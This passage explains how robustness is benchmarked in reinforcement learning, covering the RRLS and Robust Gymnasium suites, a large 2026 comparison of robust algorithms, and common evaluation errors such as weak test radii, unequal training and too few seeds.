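The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), by Zouitine and colleagues, comes closest to measuring a worst case. It has six MuJoCo tasks and varies up to three physical parameters over an even grid. For the walker, for example, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4 around a normal value of 0.7. The suite reports both the minimum and the average over the grid. It rescales scores so that TD3, an ordinary actor-critic method, gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters, gets 1. The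 results below are averages over five tasks, with ten training runs per method:

| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Noisy action-robust training | −0.58 | −0.58 |

As in the invented example, the ranking depends on the measure. Domain randomisation has the best average score, and M2TD3 has the best worst-case score. Compared with ordinary TD3, RARL has a better worst-case score but a lower average. The action adversary can't change masses or friction during training, which may explain its low scores.

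*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance. It has over 60 tasks and can disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment, at random or with an adversary, at every step or only occasionally. It usually scores an agent by its return in the environment where it is deployed, not by its lowest return over a set of environments. Some of its tests also apply the disturbance during training, so they measure how well an agent learns under known conditions. When noise appeared only after training, the ordinary methods PPO and SAC lost performance especially quickly.

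Gu and colleagues also used a language model as an adversary that generates false observations from the task, the state and the reward. These observations lowered the performance of a PPO agent more than uniform noise did, but this attack doesn't test robustness to changed transitions.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include both suites, describes them as new and not widely used.

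In the largest recent comparison, from October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms in 220 altered settings, with five training runs each. In the walking tasks, for example, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% to 40%. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 is an expert or another strong reference, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew.

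Part of this lead comes from the standard algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three methods that learn from recorded data with a generative model scored 9.8 points above the standard group, but only 2.5 points above their base algorithm (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Methods that disturb the simulator during training, such as RARL and domain randomisation, scored 6.6 points above their base algorithms (interval 3.8 to 9.6).

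The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. ATLA-SA, which trains against false observations, also scored highest under disturbed actions, and domain randomisation scored highest under both changed dynamics and delays. These scores are all averages over fixed settings, so they do not show which method has the highest robust value.

### Common errors and how to spot them

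**The test is weaker than the stated radius.** The hardest setting in the results table lies inside the range the agent was supposed to withstand, and the ordinary baseline loses almost nothing there. In a small test by He and colleagues, all the robust policies beat the ordinary one once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. Testing only mild perturbations could have made robustness seem to do nothing but reduce performance. Random noise is often too weak even at the full radius, because it rarely hits the worst case.

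Results are hard to interpret when a policy is tested on larger changes than it was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained the walking robots with domain randomisation on changes of up to 10%, but tested them on changes of up to 40%. The shrinking lead under strong changes may therefore be due to the narrow training range rather than a limit of the method.

An untuned baseline discount shows up in the hyperparameter table, usually in an appendix, as a single discount factor with no sign of a search. Chen and colleagues used 0.99 almost throughout, but on a robot-arm task the domain randomisation agent used 0.95 and its ordinary counterpart used 0.99. A shorter planning horizon may therefore account for some of the difference between them. The same tables can also show unequal training. The agents trained against false observations had about 5 million steps, following the original study,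 while their PPO baseline had 2 million.

A comparison may use **too few seeds** if the spreads overlap, the number of runs is missing, or the ± figure measures variation between episodes of one policy. One table in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for example, covers only the model from the median seed, so it can't show how often training fails. With five runs, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.24 standard deviations to each side, and with ten runs about 0.72. Even ten runs can be too few. In RRLS, M2TD3's worst-case lead over TD3 on the humanoid stand-up task is only about 0.8 standard errors, if the published spreads are standard deviations.

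A paper can choose its radius on the test set by comparing several radii under the same disturbances as in its main results and using the best one for the headline row. Herremans and colleagues compared radii on the hopper with changed torso mass, which is also one of their main tests. This is less of a concern in their case because radii from 0.045 to 0.075 all worked well and performance fell only at 0.12.

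Using separate validation settings avoids tuning hyperparameters to the test environments. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* chose hyperparameters on one set of changed masses and frictions, then trained ten new policies and tested them on eight other combinations.
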